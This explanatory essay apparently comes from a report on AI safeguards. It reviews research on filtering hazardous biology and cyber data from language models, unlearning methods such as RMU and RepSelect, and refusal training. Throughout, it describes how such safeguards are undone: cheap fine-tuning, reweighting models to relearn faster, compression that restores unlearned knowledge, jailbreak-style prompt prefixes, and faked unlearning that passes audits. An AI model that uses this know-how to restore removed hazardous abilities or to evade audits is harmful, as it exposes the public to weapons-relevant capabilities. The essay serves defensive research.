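Data filtering is meant to keep hazardous information out of a model's weights, so that even someone who downloads the model can't extract it. A censor, by contrast, restricts access to information the system still holds. Filtering works only if the model doesn't learn the same information some other way.

### What absence means

Suppose a developer moves every document that breaks the exclusion rule into a folder that the training program never opens. Replacing every file in that folder would not change the weights that the training run produces.

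Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, state this exactly. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much someone learns about one thing by seeing another. If H is the excluded data and Θ the weights, the excluded data is absent from the model when

I(H; Θ) = 0

This equation follows from two premises: training uses only the permitted documents, and these documents, along with any random choices during filtering and training, are statistically independent of the excluded ones. A developer can check the first premise in the code and records of the training run. The second is doubtful for real text, because scientists quote and summarise one another. If a permitted review article repeats a table from an excluded paper, the weights may contain information about that paper. The records can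 establish only that the excluded documents did not influence the weights except through the permitted ones. This is still one of the few provable statements about a trained network, because it concerns what went into the training program, not what the weights mean.

A model can meet this definition of absence and still know the excluded facts. For example, a developer might exclude 1,000 papers picked at random from a field of 50,000 in which every paper mentions the receptor that a certain virus uses to enter cells. The model learns about the receptor anyway, from a permitted textbook, but its weights contain no information about which 1,000 papers were excluded, so the mutual information is zero. A model may also infer an excluded fact from others that imply it, as GPT-3.5 did with Paris. The developer therefore has to test a filtered model to find out whether it is ignorant.

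### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and researchers from AISI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that contained more instructional and specialised material.

To build the filter, the team had a language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 papers associated with the WMDP benchmark. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the first phase and 9.36 percent in the second. This rule could easily remove harmless documents, such as a hospital's advice on washing hands, but the team chose to remove too much rather than too little. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the second phase and returned those that looked harmless, which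 reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 percent.

Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP's four-option biology questions right, where random guessing would get 25 percent. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the testers compare the probability it assigns to each. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this second test, while their results on general subjects hardly changed.

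Next, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

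Ten thousand steps of training costs little. The team's four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. From this, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100, assuming the attacker has the skill and a suitable dataset. EleutherAI describes its models as resisting ten thousand steps of training, not as recovering after them, so a full recovery may cost more. Even at several times the price, almost anyone with the skill and the dataset could afford the computing.

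Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous papers that a user put in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking did stop this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the hazardous text. EleutherAI argues that an attacker who can find the right text with a search tool could also read it without a model. The argument is fair for a single abstract, but less convincing when the model can find and connect dozens of papers.

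The team also tried to teach the models false biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and adding the results to the second phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the concepts to guess some answers.

### Removing documents or single words

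In a similar experiment at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of their training data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model beat random guessing by 8.7 points, and filtering removed 2.9 of them. They found no significant drop on harmless tests. The unfiltered model knew so little about these subjects that the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a strong model. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

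Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on texts that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, performed best. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. This may be because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the definition of harm may be too nuanced for simple instructions.

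Removing whole documents is often too coarse. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a developer who filters by document must either discard the gardening information or keep the medical sentence. Models can learn even from such short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for any dangerous ability, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. The training program left these tokens out when it calculated the model's error, and in the stricter version it also replaced them with a placeholder.

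At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, a slowdown of about 7,000 times. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced biology performance less than filtering documents did, for the same reduction in medical performance.

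These figures depend on good labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford added random errors, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything.

### Protein models, Evo 2 and gpt-oss

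Biologists also use language models for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters, and the models learn by filling in hidden letters. These models are small and usually have open weights, and some could help design dangerous pathogens.

In a study published by AISI in October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used four filters on the training data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

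This effect grew with model size. To test how well the models could predict the effects of mutations, the team also correlated the models' rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral data improved 99 percent as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid nearly all of this. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The exact costs may not carry over to other models, because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a family of models that is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. They also measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm.

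One of their tests shows that permitted data can teach part of what a filter removed. The team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins. Its average correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. An unfiltered model with the same extra training remained ahead, so the viral data still made a difference.

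The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, reports that harmful knowledge may still persist in the model's hidden layers, where people can recover it with common techniques. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes the same research. Any such knowledge must have come from the genomes the developers kept or from viral sequences the filter missed. Separately, other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so these results can't show how much protection the filter gave.

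Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They take this as a sign that filtering's effectiveness depends on how developers carry it out. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the filter hardly removed anything.

### Zero information does not guarantee slow relearning

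Rosati and colleagues proved that the excluded data's absence alone does not guarantee that an attacker will need a lot of training to restore the ability. Their theorem concerns any formula that uses the mutual information at release to give a minimum number of training updates the attacker will need. If the formula has to be correct for every model, the minimum it gives at zero information can't exceed one update.

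A counterexample proves this. Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer be X itself. The model multiplies X by a single weight, a, which is 0 at release. The released model has no information about the excluded data, and because it always answers 0, its answers have no information about the correct ones. Its error is (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so one update with a step size of 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

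Mutual information describes what a model reveals with its current weights. The speed of relearning depends on how the model's answers change when those weights change, and two networks that answer every question identically can respond very differently to training. The toy model relearns at once because its structure already suits the task. Similarly, a model that has learned most of biology may need very little training to learn the rest.

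Rosati and colleagues then used this idea to challenge *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the weights of EleutherAI's released models without changing any of their answers, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
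| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the earlier results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. Their data support only the narrower conclusion they also state, which is limited to these runs and this amount of training. The faster filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on, which a model can partly memorise, but was still six points behind on new questions. With only three runs, this gap may be due to chance. The experiment was also much shorter than EleutherAI's 10,000 steps, and the mathematics behind the change holds for plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm.

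The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. After a change that didn't affect its answers, an unfiltered model trained on all the hazardous papers learned as slowly as a filtered one. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. A developer who promises resistance also has to test the fastest-learning version an attacker could reach, since the attacker can choose that one.

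In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show the converse, that a model can depend on the excluded data and still be harder to retrain. Like Rathi and Radford, they filtered out medicine. Then, once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With the extra suppression, it needed 2.09 million. The suppressed model doesn't meet the definition of absence, because its weights depend on the excluded documents, but an attacker would need about 20 times as much text to retrain it.

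### Why the results differ

The published amounts of retraining differ by a factor of thousands, but they measure different things.

| Study | What the filter removed | Test of recovery | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Answers to WMDP questions | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | Medical text | Predicting medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | About 0.1 million tokens |
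| Maiwald and colleagues, up to 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

A model may learn to predict the stock phrases of medical papers long before it learns enough medicine to answer questions. A filtered model also has less to learn to match an unfiltered model that never learned much. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and EleutherAI on about 80.

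Filtering whole fields of science seems to give more durable protection than filtering niche topics, and Bengio and colleagues add that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. EleutherAI suggests this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove the facts. By contrast, a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests from almost any text, since neither requires precise knowledge. Removing more data has diminishing returns, though. For protein models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to predictions of viral proteins.

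In several of these studies, filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on those kept. In the protein study, filtered models got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew, but unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap grew. A wider gap therefore doesn't mean that a larger filtered model is less useful to an attacker.

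Nobody has published such a comparison for a model close in size to today's strongest. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through. The evidence on retraining also conflicts. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

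In practice, an attacker's access to the missing data may matter most. Maiwald and colleagues could retrain their models for under $80, not counting the cost of finding and preparing the data, because the viral sequences were in public databases. An attacker without the data couldn't do the same. The models needed data from a viral family to become good at predicting its proteins, which the team sees as encouraging for proposals to control data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. But those rules would apply only to new data. For data that is already public, filtering mainly means that an attacker has to collect it and fine-tune the model.

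That work may still deter some people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, continues to rank filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, and recommends that developers combine it with others. The ranking is reasonable as a comparison, since most alternatives fail sooner, but it doesn't show that filtering is durable enough for a model whose abilities could help someone cause a pandemic.

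### What legitimate users lose

According to the same framework, filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Most of the experiments support this, but the users with the most to lose are those with related tasks, such as virologists, who need the papers that a filter for dangerous virology removes. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine also reduced performance on biology questions, by about a third as much as on medical ones. Chen and colleagues found that harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when they set their filter too aggressively.

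Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. EleutherAI's classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training did, but a developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that the filter removed too much or too little, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer wouldn't need to train the complete model from scratch, because further training on the removed text restores much of the ability early on. They say this training would still be quite expensive for an attacker. That may be true for a very large model, but anything that makes it cheaper for the developer also makes it cheaper for an attacker with the same text.

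Roland and colleagues instead built both versions into one network. They gave a model with 800 million parameters four small removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on each subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the rest of the network only some of the time. Deleting a module left a model much like one trained without that subject, and about as hard to retrain on it using half a million tokens. A company could run the virology module only for approved virologists, and leave it out of any version that people can download. One training run produced the equivalent of five filtered models. When only some of the documents on a subject had labels, the method removed the model's ability in that subject far more effectively than filtering did, because a filter leaves every unlabelled document in the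 training data.

### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

Filtering can itself create danger, because a model that has never read that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed can't warn someone who is about to mix them. A filtered model also may not indicate that it lacks the relevant information. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were mostly coherent but false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

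Some researchers argue that a model has to understand harmful material to refuse reliably to produce it. Two teams that filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data found that their models, even after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on that text. EleutherAI tested models from one of these teams and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes either. It speculates that understanding bad behaviour helps a model resist it, but that scientific knowledge is different because a model that lacks the facts can't reveal them, even if someone tricks it into trying.

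Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions and answer others, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model that had been trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents declined other questions almost as often as medical ones. So a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about, but how well it learns this depends on how the developer filtered the data.

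They think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognise medicine but not to make distinctions within it. In their tests, the filtered models' internal signals were worse than an unfiltered model's at separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who removed virology could therefore probably train the model to decline questions about viruses in general, but would find it harder to train it to explain how a vaccine works while declining to explain how to evade one.

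## Forgotten: removing knowledge from a trained model

A developer who discovers hazardous knowledge in a trained model may not be able to afford a second training run with a stricter filter. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that alters the existing model. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a company could delete someone's records from a model without training a new one for every request. Their definitions of success assume that someone can list the records to remove.

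### Three meanings of unlearning

Exact unlearning is defined by comparison with retraining the model from scratch on the remaining data. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many slightly different models, some more probable than others. Unlearning is exact if it is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that matching a retrained model's answers to a finite set of prompts doesn't establish this.

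Retraining without the unwanted data is exact by definition, and a method called SISA reduces the computation needed. The developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes this as rarely practical for large language models, because it needs a special training process and much more storage. SISA would also save no computation if the unwanted knowledge came from documents in all ten parts, since every model would need retraining.

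Certified removal allows a small difference from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, write D for the training data, x for the record to remove, A for the training method and M for the removal method. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x and every set T of possible models,

e^−ε ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

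As in differential privacy, a smaller ε allows a smaller difference. With ε = 0, unlearning is exact. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, adds a small allowance δ:

P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged.

Guo and colleagues proved that this is possible for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The proof requires a penalty on large weights and a smooth, convex measure of error, so that there is a single best set of weights. Their method estimates what the best weights would be without the record and changes the model's weights to match in one step.

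For least-squares regression, the jump lands exactly on the new best point, so ε is 0. For logistic regression, it lands close by, and the remaining error could reveal something about the deleted record. Random noise hides this error, but the developer must add it during the original training. More noise gives a smaller δ, with δ = 1.5 × e^(−c²/2), where c sets the amount of noise. For c = 4, δ is about 0.0005.

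A neural network's error generally has no single lowest point, so this proof doesn't cover language models. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites later work on certified unlearning for nonconvex functions and for neural networks.

Behavioural unlearning, the third meaning, requires only that the model behave as if it lacked the knowledge. Nobody has to identify a training record or define a retrained model for comparison. Researchers can test for it directly, but only with the questions and attacks they think of.

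### Knowledge without a list of sources

The first two definitions fit hazardous knowledge poorly. Xu and colleagues note that a model may have learned a fact or ability from unknown records, and that a convenient set of documents to forget may omit some that contributed.

In that case, a model could perfectly unlearn that collection, and so meet the definition of unlearning, but still keep the hazardous knowledge. Similarly, a filtered model can learn an excluded fact from a permitted textbook.

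Certified removal has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues point out that if a training method is differentially private, removal can leave the model unchanged. The certificate for any single paper would be valid, but as with VaultGemma, the model could still retain a fact that many documents contain.

### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside the WMDP benchmark, aims at the third meaning. Each layer of a network turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use. RMU makes these activations useless when the text is hazardous and tries to preserve them otherwise.

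The developer needs some text to forget and some to retain. For biology, Li and colleagues used papers behind the WMDP questions as the forget text, without showing the model the questions themselves. The retain text came from Wikipedia. The method then has four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Choose a layer, a random direction u and a scale c, none of which changes afterwards.
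2. Run forget text through the model and measure how far each token's activations at that layer are from the fixed target c·u.
3. Run retain text through both models and measure how far the activations have moved from those in the frozen copy.
4. Adjust the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances, and repeat.

In symbols, averaging over the tokens t in each kind of text,

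forget term = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

retain term = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

total = forget term + α × retain term

For example, suppose a layer had only two activations, and the target was (6, 8). If the word "pathogen" in a forget document produces (3, 1), its squared distance from the target is 3² + 7² = 58. Training pushes the activations for this and every other token in the forget text towards (6, 8), so the tokens become indistinguishable to later layers. If "mountain" in a Wikipedia article used to produce (2, 5) and now produces (2, 6), the retain term is 1, and training pushes the activations back towards (2, 5). A larger α protects ordinary text more strongly.

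On the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 72.6 to 70.6 percent. But scores on ordinary virology and computer security dropped sharply, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes introductory knowledge of both subjects. They didn't apply it to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage.

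Li and colleagues also looked for traces of the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the altered models' activations could pick the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that quickly worked on the original Yi model produced gibberish from the altered one even after seven hours, though they tried it on just two questions. They still suggest that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They meant RMU for models that stay on a company's computers, where approved researchers could use the original version.

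### Removable parts and fresh copies

A developer who plans ahead can decide during training where in the network the knowledge will be stored. Training computes a gradient, which gives the correction to make to each weight. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these corrections depending on the text. When the model trains on virology text, for instance, only the weights in a reserved part of the network change. After training, the developer deletes that part.

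The removable modules that Roland and colleagues built are a less strict version of this idea. They may have outperformed filtering on partly labelled data because a module that already handles virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. Deleting the module doesn't prove that the remaining weights contain no virology. The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, so the method can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

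Distillation can remove knowledge that unlearning leaves hidden in a model. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has gone through unlearning and the student starts from random weights, knowledge that the teacher holds but never expresses has no obvious way to reach the student. Lee and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025, and *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) describes it as effective but about as expensive as pretraining.

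The student can still learn anything that the teacher's outputs reveal, including small differences in the probabilities the teacher assigns to words. Its weights also depend on the hazardous documents through the teacher, so the proof of absence that applies to a perfectly filtered model doesn't apply here, and the developer has to test the student.

### Suppressed or removed

Suppression means that a model does not express knowledge its weights still hold. An experiment from October 2026 shows how easy it is to mistake suppression for removal. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, trained models against text about cyberattacks while preventing changes along the directions that their activations take for similar but harmless requests.

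On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, the number of hazardous requests it answered fell from 93 to 8 out of 519 (17.92 to 1.54 percent). The model still answered all the matching harmless requests. But its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about computer security fell only slightly, from 49.32 to 48.01 percent, or about 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987.

Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing, without erasing the facts. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, supports this reading, as it answered nearly 99 percent of the hazardous requests before the same treatment and almost all of them afterwards. The method seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, so it does little for a model without one. Even on Qwen, putting one harmless question and answer before a hazardous request raised the share of hazardous requests it answered from 1.54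 to 15.8 percent.

The method did reduce hazardous knowledge in a third model, Granite-4.2-3B, where accuracy on the security questions fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent. But general accuracy also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 percent. The mathematics guarantees that the edit leaves signals along the protected directions unchanged in the layers it modifies, but not that it removes any hazardous fact.

### Damage to nearby knowledge

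General tests can miss much of the harm that unlearning does, because few of their questions are close to the forbidden subject. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP with 100 safe biology questions and 100 safe computer security questions that resemble the hazardous ones. They also used adversarial prompts to try to recover the hazardous answers. The table shows some of their biology results as percentages of correct answers.

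| Model and method | Hazardous questions | Same, under the strongest attack | General knowledge | Safe questions nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | not tested | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | not tested | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |

SimNPO trains a model to treat hazardous answers as undesirable. On Llama, it appeared to suppress hazardous knowledge as well as RMU when the questions were direct, but attacks recovered most of the lost accuracy. RMU resisted attacks much better, but it left the model unable to answer most of the safe questions. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the general knowledge score by only about one point but halved the score on safe questions about related topics, so a developer who checked only the general score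 would have thought the method almost harmless.

GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and a human expert checked only those on computer security. With 100 questions per field, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not a fall from 98 to 47. That fall also matches the damage to virology that Li and colleagues found in 2024.

### What compression brings back

People who run models on their own computers often compress them first, and this can undo unlearning without anyone attacking the model. For example, 4-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 allowed values. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.31240 to 0.31241 and the nearest allowed value is 0.312, both versions round to 0.312 and the change is lost.

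*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that existing unlearning methods typically changed each weight by an amount 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between the values a compressed model can store. In the tests, compression restored roughly 3 to 7 percentage points of accuracy in models treated with the methods that had caused the most forgetting. The methods whose effects survived compression had mostly changed the model very little.

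Sadhu and colleagues' own method concentrates its changes in a small part of the network and makes them at least as large as that gap. After compression, accuracy on hazardous biology fell another 4 points instead of recovering. The recoveries in their tests were modest, but they cite earlier work reporting recovery of up to 83 percent. A developer who releases open weights therefore has to test the compressed versions too.

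### How long removal lasts

To test whether a model has forgotten hazardous facts, evaluators can retrain it on some of them and ask about the others. If it answers correctly, its weights probably still held those other facts. Asking about the facts used in retraining can't show whether the model had forgotten them, because any model would learn them from the retraining.

Sondej and colleagues' method, RepSelect, did better on this test than five common alternatives. They compared the methods on three models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, stopping each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. They then retrained the models and measured how far the probability of a correct hazardous answer, or of an unwanted behaviour, remained below its level in the original model. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best alternative's.

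The RepSelect paper attributes the weakness of other unlearning methods to which parts of the model's response they change. The strongest patterns in a model's response to hazardous biology text mostly reflect common words and broad topics, such as viruses and outbreaks, that also appear in harmless text. In one analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, the other methods put 33 to 41 percent of their changes into the 50 strongest patterns, and an attacker's retraining put 34 percent there. Retraining therefore tends to repair what those methods damaged. RepSelect weakens these patterns in its updates, so only about 6 percent of its changes go into the top 50.

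Showing the models a few worked examples also restored little of the knowledge. With these examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 0.1 percent of the biology questions correctly after RepSelect, compared with 51.7 percent for the original model and 51.1 percent after one of the alternative methods.

These results seem to conflict with the stress tests, in which RMU was the most robust method on Llama. The results probably differ because the teams allowed different amounts of damage to the model. In the stress tests, RMU lowered Llama's general score by a third. Under Sondej and colleagues' strict limit, RMU hardly reduced the hazardous answers. This also affects the headline ratio, since a multiple of 40 is easier to reach when the best alternative achieves only a small improvement.

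The retraining was light. For biology, the attacker trained on 282 short texts ten times each, far less than EleutherAI used to retrain its filtered models. Sondej and colleagues also checked for side effects mainly with general text and MMLU, which can miss damage to neighbouring subjects. RepSelect is good evidence that unlearning can go deeper than suppression, but nobody yet knows how well it would withstand a well-resourced attacker.

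### Whether anyone can verify removal

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator cannot inspect a model's weights to confirm that the developer removed certain data, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given example.

Their argument rests on the fact that a model learns from small batches of examples, and each update depends on the average correction across a batch. Suppose one batch contains two examples that would change a weight by 2 and 4, for an average of 3. A different batch, whose examples would change it by 1 and 5, produces the same update. A dishonest company could therefore leave the model unchanged, replace every batch in its training record that contains a deleted example with a substitute, and present a plausible history in which the example never appeared.

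Thudi and colleagues found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, with a small error at each step. They conclude that a company can show only that it followed a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure while it runs. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces a proof that it ran as claimed.

This is a serious objection to certificates based on weights when the concern is privacy. It matters less for hazardous knowledge, because what a model can reveal depends on its weights and not on which documents produced them. If training without a certain paper gives exactly the same model, leaving the paper out removes no knowledge. An audit of the procedure, by contrast, can prove that a developer ran RMU correctly, but not that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge afterwards.

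Comparing the altered model with a retrained one doesn't solve the problem either, since the purpose of unlearning was to avoid retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on this comparison generally not auditable and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

But the company being audited also controls those outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked unlearning by changing only a model's final layer or intercepting particular queries, leaving the internal processing intact. About 97 percent of the fakes passed tests based on outputs. Their own test compares a model's internal activations before and after unlearning to find changes specific to the deleted data. It rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes, and judged genuine unlearning correctly 98.9 percent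 of the time when whole categories were deleted and 94.9 percent when individual examples were.

The test works only if the auditor has both models, the deleted data and software that accurately reports the activations. Zhou and colleagues tried it only on image classifiers. The test can show only that the internal processing changed in the right place, so a method such as RMU, which moves activations on purpose, might pass while leaving much of the knowledge in other layers.

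In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) ask what evidence a company could offer a user who has requested deletion. They measure how much less likely a deleted answer has become by averaging the drop in log-probability of each word between the original model and the altered one. They tested eleven unlearning methods on facts about invented authors. No method achieved all four goals of forgetting well, preserving other knowledge, providing clear evidence of deletion and hiding from outsiders which data was gone.

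Tiwary and colleagues therefore train the altered model to increase this measure directly, until each word of a deleted answer is on average about 400 times less likely than before. This makes the evidence clearer but less convincing, because the developer has trained the model to do well on the audit. The user also has to trust the company, which holds both models and computes the result.

Their system then writes its answers with the original model and uses the altered model only as a filter, discarding any draft to which the altered model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. The protection depends on this filter, because the original model still contains the knowledge meant to be removed. On news articles, where the deleted and retained material overlapped heavily, the method reduced the average score for retained knowledge from 0.569 to 0.380. Hazardous and legitimate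 biology overlap in a similar way. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the weights stay secret, and warn that releasing them would carry severe privacy risks.

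## Withheld: refusals, filters and limits on who may ask

Like Tiwary and colleagues, companies that serve the most capable models leave hazardous knowledge in them and filter access to it, partly because some customers need that knowledge. Anthropic reports that its strongest models can predict how a genetic change will affect shell assembly in a virus used for gene therapy, and warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing the ability would also take it away from gene therapists.

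### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. The developer collects requests the model should decline and others it should answer. The model generates several responses to each, people or another model choose the best one, and training makes responses of that kind more likely. After enough examples, the model also declines similar requests that were not in its training data.

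Withholding hazardous knowledge leaves it in the model's weights. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which one common training method taught a model to avoid toxic material without removing what it had learned from such material in pretraining. It also cites an argument that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. Similarly, in Ronchetti's experiment, a method meant to remove knowledge about cyberattacks mostly made the model more likely to refuse.

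Of the safeguards described here, only refusals stay with a model after a company releases its weights, but cheap fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

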